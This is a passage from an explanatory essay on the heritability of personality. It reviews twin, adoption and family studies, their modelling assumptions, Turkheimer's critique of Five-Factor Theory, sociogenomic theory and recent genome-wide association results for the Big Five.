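Including more kinds of relatives helps, but can still leave the amount of additive variance unresolved. Tellegen and colleagues describe a 1982 Swedish study that used 13 kinds of blood relatives and nine kinds of relatives by marriage. It found almost no additive variance in four of six personality measures and very little in the other two. Two years later, Hewitt showed that a simple additive model with a heritability of about 0.50 fitted the same data, so the data could not distinguish between the two conclusions.

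Later family studies use larger models and better software. Kandler, Richter and Zapko-Willmes (2019), in *The Nature and Nurture of HEXACO Personality Trait Differences*, studied 573 pairs of German twins together with many of their parents, spouses and children. (HEXACO is a model with six broad traits instead of five.) Their analysis allowed for additive and non-additive genetic effects at once, which ordinary twin data can do only with an assumption about c². But Bratko and colleagues warn that such designs usually need at least 10,000 participants because the effects they separate are so small.

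Non-additive genetic effects probably account for much of the gap. Age differences explain some of it, and the special circumstances of twins may too, but how much each contributes is still unknown. This uncertainty matters when someone quotes "about half" as the heritability of personality, because the genetic effects that make children resemble their parents account for only about a quarter of the variation in personality, at least in self-reports.

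### Twins reared apart

Heritability is simpler to estimate from identical twins who grow up in different homes. If their homes have nothing in common, only their genes can make them alike, so their correlation equals the broad heritability, with no doubling or subtraction needed.

Tellegen and colleagues at the University of Minnesota gave the same personality questionnaire to 44 identical and 27 fraternal twin pairs who had grown up apart and to 217 identical and 114 fraternal pairs who had grown up together. At least half of the pairs reared apart had been separated by about ten weeks of age, and the median time before they met again was nearly 34 years. The researchers fitted models with and without genetic effects to 14 personality measures, and the models without them did not fit any of the 14. In the full model, heritability ranged from 0.39 to 0.58, and the effect of a shared home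 was negligible for all but two measures. Three measures showed significant non-additive genetic effects, though with only 27 fraternal pairs reared apart, the study had little power to detect such effects.

By 1990, the Minnesota group had put more than 100 sets of separated twins or triplets through a week of tests. In *Sources of Human Psychological Differences*, Bouchard, Lykken and colleagues (1990) reported that identical twins reared apart were about as similar in personality as those reared together.

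A Swedish study by Pedersen, Plomin and colleagues gave a much lower heritability estimate than the Minnesota study. It found an average correlation of 0.28 among 95 identical pairs reared apart and 0.17 among 218 fraternal pairs, according to the list of studies in Bratko and colleagues. The corresponding Minnesota figures were 0.52 and 0.09. Taken at face value, the correlations for identical twins put heritability at 28% in Sweden and 52% in Minnesota.

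The standard errors imply a range of about 0.30 to 0.74 for the Minnesota correlation and about 0.09 to 0.47 for the Swedish one, so chance could account for the difference. The groups also answered different questionnaires. Age might matter too, since the Swedish twins were 59 years old on average and the Minnesota twins were 41. Kandler, Bratko and colleagues (2020), in *How Genetic and Environmental Variance in Personality Traits Shift*, note recent reports that heritability declines over the life span, though the findings are inconsistent.

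Twins reared apart also share some of their environment. All twins share a womb. Some of the Minnesota pairs lived together for their first years (the latest separation was at four and a half), and others met occasionally as children. Adoption agencies may also have placed both twins in similar homes. These shared influences would make twins more alike for reasons other than genes, so their correlation would overstate heritability.

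But these influences should affect fraternal pairs too. Tellegen and colleagues argue that agencies were unlikely to place identical and fraternal twins differently when they were so young. If that's right, similar homes can't explain why the pooled correlation is 0.45 for identical twins reared apart and only 0.16 for fraternal ones. This difference is better evidence for genetic influence than the striking resemblance of any one pair of reunited twins.

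### Adding other people's ratings

Nearly all the figures so far come from people describing themselves. A self-report reflects the trait, but also the person's mood that day, how they read the questions and how kindly they see themselves. Twins mostly don't share these other influences, so in the twin model they count towards e², along with the non-shared environment, and heritability looks smaller than it is.

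If a friend also rates each twin, researchers can separate the trait from quirks in how the twins rate themselves, because the friend will have different quirks. If a third of the variance in self-reports comes from quirks that no other rater shares, and identical twins' raw scores correlate at 0.46, their correlation on the remaining two-thirds of the variance would be 0.46 ÷ 0.67, or 0.69.

Riemann, Angleitner and Strelau (1997) studied 660 identical and 304 fraternal twin pairs in Germany. Each twin filled in a short Big Five questionnaire about themselves, and two people who knew the twin also rated them on it. Across the five traits, heritability estimates were 0.42 to 0.56 from the self-reports, 0.51 to 0.81 from the peer reports, and 0.66 to 0.79 when both were analysed together. Wolf, Angleitner and colleagues (2004), in *Genetic and environmental influences on the EPQ-RS scales*,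 obtained estimates of 0.67 to 0.86 with a different questionnaire, although the two research teams overlapped.

These high figures are for the part of a trait on which the person and their friends agree. If Ana worried constantly but hid it from her friends, the joint analysis would discard a real feature of her personality along with the errors. If private features are less heritable than visible ones, the joint analysis overestimates the heritability of the trait as a whole.

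Raters can also distort the comparison between twins. *German Observational Study of Adult Twins (GOSAT)* describes contrast effects, in which a rater compares a twin with the other twin instead of with people in general and so exaggerates their differences. Heath and colleagues found a similar bias in *Evidence for genetic influences on personality from self-reports*, a study of 826 pairs of adult female twins who described themselves and each other. Extraverted women tended to underestimate their twin's extraversion, and introverted women tended to overestimate it. The study found no significant bias for neuroticism.

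A small contrast effect can look like a non-additive genetic effect. Suppose the true correlations are 0.50 for identical twins and 0.25 for fraternal twins, as expected from additive genetic effects. If each twin's score then moves away from the other's by 5% of the other's distance from the average, the correlations become about 0.42 and 0.15. The fraternal correlation is now well under half the identical one, so an analyst would infer non-additive effects that don't exist.

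In the newest family study, which did not use twins, Mõttus and colleagues collected self-reports from 2,258 Estonians and ratings of each participant from an informant. According to the University of Edinburgh's *Inherited traits can be overstated, study shows*, the informant was usually the participant's partner. The sample contained 522 parent–child pairs, 388 sibling pairs and 476 pairs of second-degree relatives, such as aunts and nieces.

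The study compared one person's self-report with an informant's description of the relative, so that no single rater's quirks affected both scores. For parents and children, these correlations averaged 0.12. But self-reports and informants' ratings of the same person correlated at only 0.49, so even two people with identical traits would correlate no higher than that. Dividing 0.12 by 0.49 to correct for this gives about 0.24. The study's overall estimate of the correlation was about 0.20 for both parent–child and sibling pairs, roughly a third higher than usual. The heritability estimate was about 40%, compared with about 26% in typical family studies that rely on self-reports.

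Better measurement raises the family estimate from about 0.26 to 0.40 and the twin estimate from around 0.5 to around 0.7, but it does not narrow the gap between them. Errors in self-reports can therefore explain why both kinds of study gave low figures, but not why the two disagree.

Even a heritability of 40% doesn't make family members very alike. If traits follow a bell curve and parents and children correlate at 0.20, the child of a parent with above-average conscientiousness has about a 56% chance of being above average too, compared with 50% for a child picked at random.

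Mõttus and colleagues also tested for effects of the shared environment in a larger sample of 32,004 people who had given only self-reports. If only genes made relatives alike, parents and children, or siblings, should be twice as alike as second-degree relatives. If living together also made people alike, they should be more than twice as alike, because they have usually shared a home. Among the women, parents and children correlated at 0.16, siblings at 0.14 and second-degree relatives at 0.07, which is close to what genes alone would predict. This agrees with the adoption results, and it doesn't depend on twins or on adoptive parents, who are not typical parents.

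### Testing the assumptions

All estimates from the twin model depend on its assumptions. In *How Close to the Mark Might Published Heritability Estimates Be?*, Maraun, Heene and Sckopke start from the premise that the standard model misrepresents the genetics of human traits, and ask how inaccurate this makes the estimates. Whether an estimate is too high or too low depends on which assumption fails.

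The model's **equal environments assumption** is that the surroundings that shape personality are no more alike for identical twins than for fraternal twins. If this is false, the model overestimates heritability. For example, if more similar treatment adds 0.05 to the identical twins' correlation and nothing to the fraternal twins', the estimate will be 0.10 too high, because Falconer's formula doubles the difference between the two correlations.

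Parents dress many identical twins alike, and people mix them up. In 1976, Loehlin and Nichols tested whether such treatment makes twins' personalities more alike, using a large sample of American twins who had taken a national scholarship examination. As Tellegen and colleagues recount, Loehlin and Nichols compared identical twins who had been treated more alike, for example by wearing the same clothes, with identical twins who hadn't. Because the twins in every pair were genetically identical, differences in genetic similarity couldn't explain the result. The pairs who had been treated more alike were barely more similar in personality, so similar experiences could account for only a small fraction of the twins' resemblance.

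That is good evidence about the kinds of treatment Loehlin and Nichols measured, but it doesn't cover other kinds. Separated twins provide a broader check, since they didn't have the same parents dressing them alike. The pooled correlation for identical twins is only 0.02 lower when they grow up apart, which suggests that special treatment at home has little effect. But the interval around the reared-apart figure runs from 0.27 to 0.62, so the true difference could be much larger. Identical twins also look alike even when raised apart, and strangers may treat them similarly because of it. The assumption is probably not badly wrong for personality, but the evidence doesn't show that it is exactly right.

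The model also assumes no assortative mating, meaning that people don't choose partners who resemble them in the trait. If conscientious people marry each other, a child's two parents tend to carry similar variants, and fraternal twins will share more than half of the relevant genetic differences. This raises the correlation between fraternal twins but not between identical twins, who already share all of these differences. Because the gap between the two correlations shrinks, Falconer's formula underestimates heritability and overestimates the effect of shared environment. Parent–child studies instead overestimate heritability, because a child resembles her mother partly through genes inherited from her father.

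For personality, the error from assortative mating should be small. If a trait has a² = 0.34 and spouses correlate at 0.20, one generation of such marriages would raise the fraternal twins' correlation by only about 0.01 and lower the heritability estimate by about 0.02. Family designs that include spouses, like the German HEXACO study, can estimate this effect rather than assume it is zero. Assortative mating also can't explain why fraternal twins are less than half as alike as identical twins, since it would make fraternal twins more alike and, if anything, hide some of the non-additive effects.

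The twin model treats genes and environment as separate influences whose effects add up, but the two can be correlated. Parents who are keen readers may give a child both genes for curiosity and a house full of books. Both twins get the books, whether they are identical or fraternal, so the model counts this as shared environment. Since studies find so little shared environment for personality, correlations of this kind can't be adding much to the twin estimates.

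A sociable child may seek out company and become more sociable as a result. Identical twins tend to seek out the same things, so this effect is counted as entirely genetic in twin models, even though it passed through the environment. Whether that makes the heritability estimate wrong depends on what one wants to conclude about causes.

Genes may also have larger effects in some surroundings than in others, which geneticists call gene–environment interaction. The model counts this interaction as part of the genetic share if the twins share those surroundings, such as a religious upbringing, and as part of e² if they don't, which lowers the heritability estimate.

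Researchers can look for gene-environment interactions by checking whether twin correlations differ between environments. Bratko and colleagues cite a study by Boomsma and colleagues in which genetic factors had less influence on disinhibition, a lack of self-restraint, among people with a religious upbringing. In the studies they review, three of four found an interaction for neuroticism, both studies of extraversion found one, and the two studies of impulsivity had conflicting results. Many studies of interactions with particular genes have not replicated well. Where an interaction is real, a single heritability figure is an average across environments and may not hold for either a strict religious home or a permissive one.

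## Whether heritable means endogenous

McCrae and Costa took the heritability of traits, together with the small effect of sharing a home, as evidence that traits are endogenous. Even if the twin studies are right, that conclusion also assumes that genes produce their effect inside the body and not through what happens to the person. Twin studies don't test this assumption, because they count both routes as genetic. If a child's genes lead her to seek out company, and the company makes her more sociable, that counts as a genetic effect.

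### What a heritability figure leaves open

Heritability concerns differences within a population, so it can be zero for a trait that genes produce in everyone. The psychologist Eric Turkheimer (2016) gives the example of having two arms. Genes guide the growth of arms in every embryo, but people hardly differ in how many they have, and genetic differences explain almost none of the exceptions.

A heritability figure also doesn't apply to any one person. Spain and Harms (2014), in *A sociogenomic perspective on neuroscience in organizational behavior*, repeat an old comparison with a rectangle, where it makes no sense to ask whether length or width contributes more to the area. If a hundred rectangles are all 10 centimetres long, differences in width explain all the differences in area, but each rectangle's area still depends on both its length and its width.

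A heritability of 100% can be misleading about causes. In 1972 the sociologist Christopher Jencks imagined a nation that refuses to send red-haired children to school. These children don't learn to read, so the genes for red hair lower reading scores, and illiteracy counts as heritable.

To put invented numbers on this, suppose that 4% of children have red hair, that red hair requires inheriting the red version of one gene from both parents, and that every child except those with red hair learns to read. Identical twins always have the same hair color, so their literacy correlates at 1. The fraternal twin of a red-haired child has a 36% chance of having red hair too, which gives a correlation of 0.33. With the shared environment set to zero, the twin equations put heritability at 100%. Adoption studies would give the same result, because identical twins raised in different homes would still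 match perfectly, while adoptive siblings would be no more alike than strangers. Both kinds of study would point to genes rather than upbringing, even though a change in the law would end the illiteracy within a generation.

Something similar could happen with personality. If adults smile more at pretty babies, and the smiles make those babies more outgoing, then genes for facial features are also genes for extraversion. Experience would then shape the trait, contrary to Five-Factor Theory.

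Genes predict some of what people experience. According to *Celebrating a Century of Research in Behavioral Genetics*, measures of parenting, social support and life events are about 25% heritable on average. That is consistent with routes like the one through the smiles, but it doesn't show how much of the heritability of personality depends on them.

### Divorce and Huntington's disease

Turkheimer summed up decades of twin and adoption research in three "laws", which Spain and Harms list. The first is that all human behavioural traits are heritable. The second is that growing up in the same family has a smaller effect than genes. The third is that genes and families together leave a large part of the variation unexplained.

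The first law makes it hard to use heritability to identify basic tendencies, because it applies to divorce. According to the writer Judith Harris, quoted by Econlib (2008), a study of 1,500 pairs of adult twins attributed about half of the variation in divorce to genes and none to the home the twins grew up in. Turkheimer and others later challenged the claim that divorce runs in families only through heredity. On the twin study's estimate, divorce is about as heritable as extraversion, but nobody thinks it is an abstract potential inside the organism. It depends on finding a spouse, how the spouse behaves, and a court's decision. In Five-Factor Theory, divorce belongs to the objective biography, at the opposite end of the system from the genes.

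Learned styles of behaviour can also be as heritable as the Big Five. Spain and Harms describe a twin study by Johnson and colleagues in which heritability was 59% for "transformational" leadership, which relies on inspiring people, and 49% for "transactional" leadership, which relies on rewarding and correcting them. Under Five-Factor Theory, both would presumably be characteristic adaptations.

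Differences in heritability don't help distinguish one personality trait from another either. Turkheimer writes that researchers spent 50 years trying to find out which traits were the most heritable before they gave up. In *Genetic and Environmental Continuity in Personality Development*, Briley and Tucker-Drob (2014) found some significant differences among the Big Five, but these amounted to about 1% of the variance.

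Turkheimer therefore distinguishes two kinds of genetic explanation. A weak genetic explanation means only that genetic differences are correlated with differences in behaviour, by whatever route. He compares it to finding that cities with similar demographics have similar crime rates. We could call this "demographic influence" on crime, but we still wouldn't know why some cities have more crime than others.

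A strong genetic explanation traces a difference between people to a specific genetic mechanism. Huntington's disease causes both dementia and involuntary movements, and we can understand why they occur together only once we know that a single mutation produces both. A strong explanation could involve many genes, if researchers could count them and specify how they affect the nervous system and, through it, behaviour. Turkheimer says that if someone found such a network for divorce, we would have to think of divorce as more like a disease or a compulsion. He later named the two cases "outcome heritability" and "essence heritability", and he explains the terms in *The Unbearable Incoherence of Heritability*, published in Psychiatry at the Margins.

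Five-Factor Theory needs a strong explanation, since it posits a distinct biological source for each trait. Twin studies provide a weak one.

### The phenotypic null hypothesis

In 2014 Turkheimer, Pettersson and Horn proposed the phenotypic null hypothesis. (A phenotype is an observed characteristic, as opposed to the genes behind it.) Under this hypothesis, traits are heritable and related traits share some of their genetic background, but studying the genetic variation will reveal no further structure, because it is organised in the same way as the personalities we already observe.

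The evidence comes from twin studies of several traits at once. If one twin's talkativeness predicts the other twin's cheerfulness more strongly in identical pairs than in fraternal pairs, some of the same genes affect both characteristics. Researchers can repeat this for every pair of characteristics to build one table of genetic correlations and another of environmental correlations, and then factor-analyse each table. Turkheimer reports that both tables give the five-factor model. McCrae and colleagues called this the "puzzle of parallel structure" in 2001.

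Five genetic sources would explain why genetic influences on personality fall into five groups, but not why the effects of accidents, friendships and jobs fall into the same five. For comparison, genes that lengthen the left leg also lengthen the right, and so does a good diet, because of how bodies grow. The genetic correlation alone doesn't show that DNA contains a special "leg factor". Similarly, the five factors might reflect how a developed personality works, whether genes or experiences influence it.

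McCrae and his co-authors suspected that the parallel came partly from the questionnaires. People have shared ideas about which traits go together, so their mistakes in describing themselves may follow the five-factor pattern, and twin models count such mistakes as non-shared environment. When the researchers used other people's ratings to separate these biases from real environmental effects, only the biases clearly showed the five-factor structure. If that result holds up, the parallel is much less of a problem for Five-Factor Theory, but the result still wouldn't supply the mechanisms that a strong explanation needs.

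A null hypothesis is a default that evidence can overturn, and Turkheimer doesn't claim to know the outcome for every trait. He places extraversion and schizophrenia somewhere on a line between Huntington's disease and divorce, and says scientists haven't yet determined where.

### How Five-Factor Theory can answer

Proponents of Five-Factor Theory can accept that everything is heritable, including characteristic adaptations. Allik and colleagues compare a trait score to a score on a vocabulary test, which depends both on the words someone has learned and on an underlying ability to learn words. Both the ability and the number of words someone knows could be heritable, even though the words themselves have to be learned.

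An outcome can also be heritable because its causes are heritable. *If everything is genetic then nothing is genetic*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, uses the example of education. If genes affect intelligence, and more intelligent people do better in exams and gain more from staying in school, then years of schooling will be heritable. Divorce could likewise be heritable because hot-tempered or anxious people have more trouble staying married. We should expect this if traits are inherited and have consequences, so the heritability of divorce is not evidence against basic tendencies.

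This seems to me the best answer available to Five-Factor Theory, and it has a testable consequence. If habits, interests and life events inherit their heritability from basic tendencies, there is a limit on how heritable they can be. Suppose that traits account for 20% of the variation in people's interest in the arts. Even if the traits were completely heritable, they could pass on a heritability of at most 20%. If interest in the arts then turned out to be 40% heritable, at least half of the genetic influence would have to arrive by another route. (Poorly measured traits would make the gap look bigger than it is.)

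Some results fit the answer well. Briley and Tucker-Drob cite a study by McAdams, Gregory and Eley in which genetic influences on personality could account for those on negative life events and parenting. In Johnson and colleagues' leadership study, genetic influences on transformational leadership correlated 0.58 with those on conscientiousness and 0.56 with those on openness.

Studies disagree about whether personality traits explain how genes influence who becomes a leader. Ilies and colleagues pooled earlier research and estimated that at least 17% of the variation was genetic, with genes acting through personality traits. A twin study by Arvey and colleagues attributed 30% of the variation in holding a leadership role to genes but found no evidence that any of this influence came through the traits it measured.

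A broader comparison is less favourable to the theory. *Core and Surface Characteristics for the Description and Theory of Personality* (Kandler, Zimmermann and McAdams, 2014) examined whether broad traits form a biological core underneath "surface" characteristics such as motives, values and interests. It found that the two kinds of characteristic overlap relatively little, both in how they group together and in their genetic and environmental causes. If people inherited their interests and values mainly through the Big Five, the overlap in causes should be large.

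McCrae and Costa could reply that their list of basic tendencies also includes intelligence and musical ability, and that an interest in the arts might draw on those. But they would need to say in advance which characteristics are basic. Otherwise, a proponent could add another basic tendency whenever the known traits failed to explain the heritability of some interest.

### What the environmental shares show

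The other half of McCrae and Costa's case was the small effect of the shared environment. This is good evidence that, within the range of homes studied, growing up together does little to make siblings alike. It doesn't show that parents have no effect, because a strict father might make one daughter careful and the other rebellious. His strictness would then count as non-shared environment because it made the sisters different. An experience that everyone in a country has, such as compulsory schooling, may also affect everyone's conscientiousness and still explain none of the differences between people. In Jencks's imaginary country, the shared environment explains none of the differences in literacy, even though a school rule causes all the illiteracy.

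Much of the variance in personality is attributed to the non-shared environment, but a lot of that is measurement error. Briley and Tucker-Drob found that the non-shared environment averaged 52% of the variance before they corrected for unreliable questionnaires and 31% afterwards. The remaining 31% needn't all come from experience, because it would also include chance differences in how twins' brains developed before birth.

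Researchers have had little success in finding the experiences involved. Turkheimer and Waldron reported in 2000 that measured features of the environment accounted for less than 5% of the non-shared variance. McCrae and Costa cite such failures as support for their view. But the failures would also make sense if the important experiences were accidents, illnesses and chance meetings that differ from one person to the next. Plomin and Daniels called this possibility the "gloomy prospect" in 1987, because such events would shape personality but would probably be a dead end for research.

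Retesting twins years later can show whether the non-shared share is only noise. Random errors on one questionnaire don't recur on another taken five years later, and a bad mood on the day of the test doesn't last. If the same non-genetic differences between twins are still there years later, something more durable is responsible.

### Genetic and environmental sources of stability

Tucker-Drob and Briley (2015) complain that personality theorists rely on just two findings from behaviour genetics: that traits are 40% to 60% heritable, and that the rest is non-shared environment. Neither figure shows how genetic and environmental influences change as people develop.

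Before Briley and Tucker-Drob's 2014 meta-analysis, there was little evidence about where the stability of traits comes from. A 2000 review of personality stability cited only one relevant study, in which McGue, Bacon and Lykken estimated from 127 twin pairs that genes accounted for about 80% of stability over ten years. That estimate would fit Five-Factor Theory very well. Briley and Tucker-Drob combined 24 longitudinal studies covering 21,057 sibling pairs, nearly all of them twins, aged from 1 to 86.

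They split the correlation between people's scores at two ages into a genetic and an environmental part:

stability = (a₁ × r_A × a₂) + (e₁ × r_E × e₂)

Here a₁² and a₂² are the genetic shares of the variance at the first and second age, and e₁² and e₂² are the environmental shares. The correlation r_A measures how much the same genetic influences operate at both ages, and r_E measures this for environmental influences. Researchers estimate r_A by checking how much better one twin's score at, say, 20 predicts the other's score at 25 in identical twins than in fraternal twins.

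For example, suppose a trait is 50% heritable at both ages, the genetic correlation between the ages (r_A) is 0.8, and people's scores at the two ages correlate at 0.6. The genetic part of the 0.6 correlation is √0.5 × 0.8 × √0.5 = 0.40. That leaves 0.20 for the environment, so genes account for two-thirds of the stability.

If traits mature from within, as Five-Factor Theory claims, the genetic part should grow as personality becomes more stable, and the environmental part should stay small. If stable jobs, marriages and friendships hold personality in place, as rival theories claim, the environmental part should grow. The table gives estimates from smooth curves fitted to the data, for tests about five and a half years apart. The researchers fitted each curve separately, so the two parts don't always add up exactly to the total.

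| Age at first test | Genetic part | Environmental part | Correlation between tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.38 | 0.17 | 0.55 |
| 30 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.64 |
| 60 | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.69 |

The environmental contribution to stability was close to zero in early childhood and then grew for decades, while the genetic contribution levelled off by about age eight. Genetic influences became more stable, with r_A rising from about 0.55 in infancy to almost 1 by age 30. But heritability fell from nearly 70% to 40–50% over the same period, and the two changes roughly cancelled out.

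The findings partly support each side. As Five-Factor Theory predicts, genes made the largest contribution to stability throughout, and genetic influences hardly changed after age 30. But most of the increase in stability came from environmental influences, a result the theory does not predict.

One weakness is that parents usually rate young children, whereas adults rate themselves, so a change of rater could look like an effect of age. When Briley and Tucker-Drob used only self-reports, which started at age nine, heritability no longer fell significantly. The environment still accounted for most of the increase, but by a smaller margin (0.31, compared with 0.14 for the genetic part). The analysis also couldn't separate additive from non-additive genetic effects, because many of the original studies had reported only additive models.

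The stable environmental part of personality variation is almost zero in toddlers. A defender of Five-Factor Theory could attribute this part to biological accidents, but differences that arose before birth should already make twins differ consistently at that age. The defender would have to add that these differences take decades to show.

A more promising view is that the questionnaires measure habits as well as traits. Suppose that Ana, our bookkeeper, has an identical twin who runs a beach café. Because of her office job, Ana files on time year after year, so she scores higher than her sister on conscientiousness at both 30 and 40, though their basic tendencies could be the same. The test that Allik and colleagues propose for differences between cultures would also help here. If such twins differ only on the items about paperwork, the lasting difference is in their habits.

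### The sociogenomic alternative

In 2008 Brent Roberts and Joshua Jackson proposed a sociogenomic theory of personality that rejects the idea of an inner core insulated from experience. The theory relies on gene expression, the process by which cells use the information in a gene to make proteins and other molecules. A nerve cell and a skin cell have the same DNA but use different parts of it, and what happens to an organism can change which genes its cells use. Roberts and Jackson write that the genome depends on the environment "for activation and maintenance". Spain and Harms conclude that genes and experience affect behaviour in the same way, through the set of genes active at a given moment.

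Roberts explains how experience could then change a trait. A professor organises her course more carefully, her students approve, and their approval makes her feel good about her work. She stays organised and becomes more organised in other situations too. At first only her temporary states change. If the pattern continues long enough, it alters gene expression or the structure of her brain, and she becomes more conscientious.

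In the revised Five-Factor Theory, outside events can also change traits by acting on their biological bases. But McCrae and Costa place such effects "outside the confines of personality proper", whereas Roberts and Jackson think experience ordinarily changes traits through biology as people develop, and an approving class would be enough to start that process.

Briley and Tucker-Drob think the near-perfect stability of genetic influences after age 30 poses a difficulty for the sociogenomic view. They infer that typical changes in adulthood don't meaningfully alter the expression of genes relevant to personality. I think the inference is too strong. If a stressful job changed gene expression in one identical twin but not the other, the twins would come to differ, and the change would appear in the model as non-shared environment. The genetic correlation, r_A, would fall only if people with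 similar genes changed in similar ways. So the result is evidence against that kind of change, but it doesn't rule out changes like the professor's.

Flexible gene expression doesn't invalidate the twin findings either. Turkheimer thinks genetic influence is real, so he asks critics who use research on gene regulation to dismiss it not to cite him in support.

The sociogenomic account of the professor is still mostly a hypothesis about how her students' approval could affect her conscientiousness. Researchers could test it by following identical twins whose working lives diverge and checking whether gene expression changes before conscientiousness does. The expression that matters most is presumably in the brain, where it is very hard to measure in living people.

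## Evidence from DNA

Twin and family studies infer genetic influence without examining DNA. Since the 1990s, researchers have also searched for the specific DNA differences that influence personality. This search matters for Five-Factor Theory because a trait with a biological source should be associated with some differences in DNA, and biologists can start from a known variant when they look for a mechanism.

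### Candidate genes

Researchers first studied genes chosen in advance for what they do in the brain. Many antidepressants block the serotonin transporter, a protein that clears the chemical messenger serotonin from the gaps between nerve cells. The transporter's gene comes in a shorter and a longer version, and in 1996 Klaus-Peter Lesch and colleagues reported that, among 505 people, those with the shorter version scored higher on neuroticism. They estimated that the gene accounted for 3% to 4% of the variance in scores. That year, two other teams linked a version of DRD4, the gene for a dopamine receptor, to novelty seeking. Many follow-up studies of both genes contradicted one another, and the larger ones mostly found little or no association.

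The samples were far too small. In the largest study to date, a typical variant associated with extraversion accounts for at most about 0.004% of the variance. A researcher would need almost 200,000 people to have a good chance of detecting one such variant, even in a single test at the usual 5% threshold. In a sample of 505, an association is significant only if it seems to explain at least about 0.8% of the variance, nearly 200 times the variant's actual share. A study that small could therefore detect the variant only when chance greatly exaggerated its effect, and a second study would then usually fail to find it. Researchers could also test several genes against several traits and publish whichever pair gave a significant result.

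### How a genome-wide association study works

A genome-wide association study (GWAS) tests variants across the whole genome, whether or not anyone has a theory about them. Most are single-nucleotide polymorphisms, or SNPs, which are places where some people have one DNA letter and others have a different one. The procedure has five steps:

1. A laboratory reads several hundred thousand SNPs from each person's saliva or blood. Software fills in millions more by comparing the results with a reference set of sequenced genomes. This works because people inherit neighbouring variants together in blocks.
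2. For each SNP, the analyst chooses one of the two letters and counts how many copies each person has, which can be 0, 1 or 2.
3. The analyst fits a line that relates this count to the trait score.
4. The analyst repeats this for every SNP and keeps those with a p-value below 5 × 10⁻⁸. With ten million SNPs, the usual 5% threshold would produce about 500,000 false alarms.
5. Neighbouring SNPs often pass the threshold together, so the analyst keeps only the strongest in each group, called the lead variant.

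The line in the third step is:

y_i = α + β_j x_ij + covariates + ε_i

Here y_i is person i's trait score, x_ij is the number of copies of SNP j that person i has, and β_j is the difference in score associated with each extra copy. The covariates usually include age, sex and measures of ancestry. Without the ancestry measures, a variant that is more common in East Asia than elsewhere would correlate with chopstick use even if it had no effect on it.

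A lead variant marks a region of the genome. The variant that affects the trait may be another one nearby, and finding it takes further work.

### From single variants to totals

Adding up the lead variants would underestimate the influence of common DNA differences, since most of the effects are too weak to pass the threshold. SNP heritability is the share of trait differences associated with all the common SNPs measured, significant or not. One way to estimate it, called LD score regression, needs only the results of a GWAS. A SNP that people inherit along with many others picks up some of the effects of its neighbours. If thousands of variants influence a trait, SNPs with many correlated neighbours should therefore show stronger associations on average:

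E(χ²_j) = 1 + N h² ℓ_j / M + N a

χ²_j measures the strength of the evidence that SNP j is associated with the trait, N is the number of people, M is the number of SNPs and h² is the SNP heritability. The LD score ℓ_j is the sum of the squared correlations between SNP j and nearby SNPs. The term N a accounts for confounding, such as leftover differences in ancestry, which should inflate χ² by about the same amount for all SNPs.

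If N is 600,000, M is five million, h² is 0.08 and there is no confounding, a SNP with an LD score of 10 has an expected χ² of 1.10, and a SNP with a score of 200 has an expected χ² of 2.92. In practice, the analyst knows the χ² values and LD scores and estimates h² from them.

A polygenic index turns the same results into one number per person. The analyst multiplies the number of copies a person has of each SNP by that SNP's estimated effect and adds up the products:

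index_i = w_1 x_i1 + w_2 x_i2 + … + w_M x_iM

The weights w are the β estimates from the GWAS, adjusted for noise and for correlation between neighbouring SNPs. Researchers check how well the index predicts the trait in people who weren't in the GWAS. Because the weights contain errors, the index explains less of the variance in the trait than the SNP heritability, which is the most it could explain even if the GWAS were infinitely large.

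### The Revived Genomics of Personality Consortium

The first genome-wide association study (GWAS) of the Big Five, in 2010, covered 17,375 adults and found two significant variants for openness, one for conscientiousness and none for the other traits (reviewed in Gupta, Galimberti and Liu, 2024, *A genome-wide investigation into the underlying genetic architecture of personality traits*). A later study of extraversion in 63,030 people also found none. Gupta and colleagues' 2024 study had between 237,390 and 682,688 people for each trait. It found 208 regions of the genome associated with neuroticism, but only two for conscientiousness and three for agreeableness.

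On 2 September 2026, Ted Schwaba and colleagues in the Revived Genomics of Personality Consortium published a much larger study in Nature, *Robust inference and correlates from genetic associations with personality*. It combined 46 cohorts, totaling 611,037 to 1.14 million people depending on the trait. The team found 1,260 lead variants, 824 of them new. Common variants accounted for 4.8% to 9.3% of the variance in each trait.

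The breakdown below comes from *Robust inference and widespread genetic correlates from a large-scale genetic association study*, a 2025 preprint by Schwaba, Clapp Sullivan and colleagues. The breakdown also includes three neuroticism variants on the X chromosome that they added before publication.

| Trait | People | Lead variants | SNP heritability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 662,617 | 258 | 9.3% |
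| Agreeableness | 611,037 | 39 | 4.8% |
| Conscientiousness | 641,167 | 131 | 7.1% |
| Neuroticism | 1,136,711 | 706 | 8.3% |
| Openness | 611,985 | 126 | 7.4% |

No single genetic variant has much effect on personality. In the preprint, the median lead variant for extraversion raised scores by 0.009 standard deviations per copy, which would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 50.35th. Lead variants have some of the easiest effects to detect, so most other variants must have smaller effects. Schwaba and colleagues estimated the effective number of independent common variants at about 16,180 for the typical trait. At least for the four traits other than neuroticism, genetic influence was spread across variants about as widely as, or more widely than, for 31 of 32 other characteristics in an earlier comparison, including schizophrenia.

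For a strong genetic explanation in Turkheimer's sense, researchers would have to count the genes involved and work out what they do. The consortium has begun counting them. It's hard to see how anyone could trace thousands of such small effects one by one. If conscientiousness has a distinct biological source, researchers will probably have to find it at a later stage in the causal process, where many of the effects combine.

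The results also bear on Turkheimer's phenotypic null hypothesis, which holds that genetic influences on personality are organised in the same way as the observed traits. The consortium estimated genetic correlations among the Big Five, which measure how far the variants that raise one trait also raise another. These mostly matched the ordinary correlations between people's scores, as the hypothesis predicts. The exception was conscientiousness and openness, which had a genetic correlation of −0.20 but an ordinary correlation of 0.08 in an earlier meta-analysis. In its replies to reviewers, which Nature published in a *Peer Review File*, the consortium offers two possible explanations. Educated people tend to score high on both traits and may be overrepresented in genetic studies, which can make the traits appear negatively correlated when they are not. Or schooling may raise both traits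 even though the variants that raise one tend to lower the other.

In the preprint, 82% of the regions containing a lead variant were associated with only one of the five traits. This is weak evidence for five separate genetic sources, because a variant that narrowly misses the significance threshold for a second trait counts as having no association with it. With effects this small, near misses must be common.

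### Prediction

The preprint tests the polygenic indices in five cohorts that were left out when the weights were calculated. Among people with European-like genomes, the indices explained between 1.0% (agreeableness) and 3.6% (extraversion) of the variance in each trait. The extraversion index therefore correlates with extraversion at 0.19, and someone with an above-average index has about a 56% chance of being more extraverted than average. That is slightly better than a prediction from one parent's questionnaire, since parents' and children's self-reports correlate at 0.13 to 0.14.

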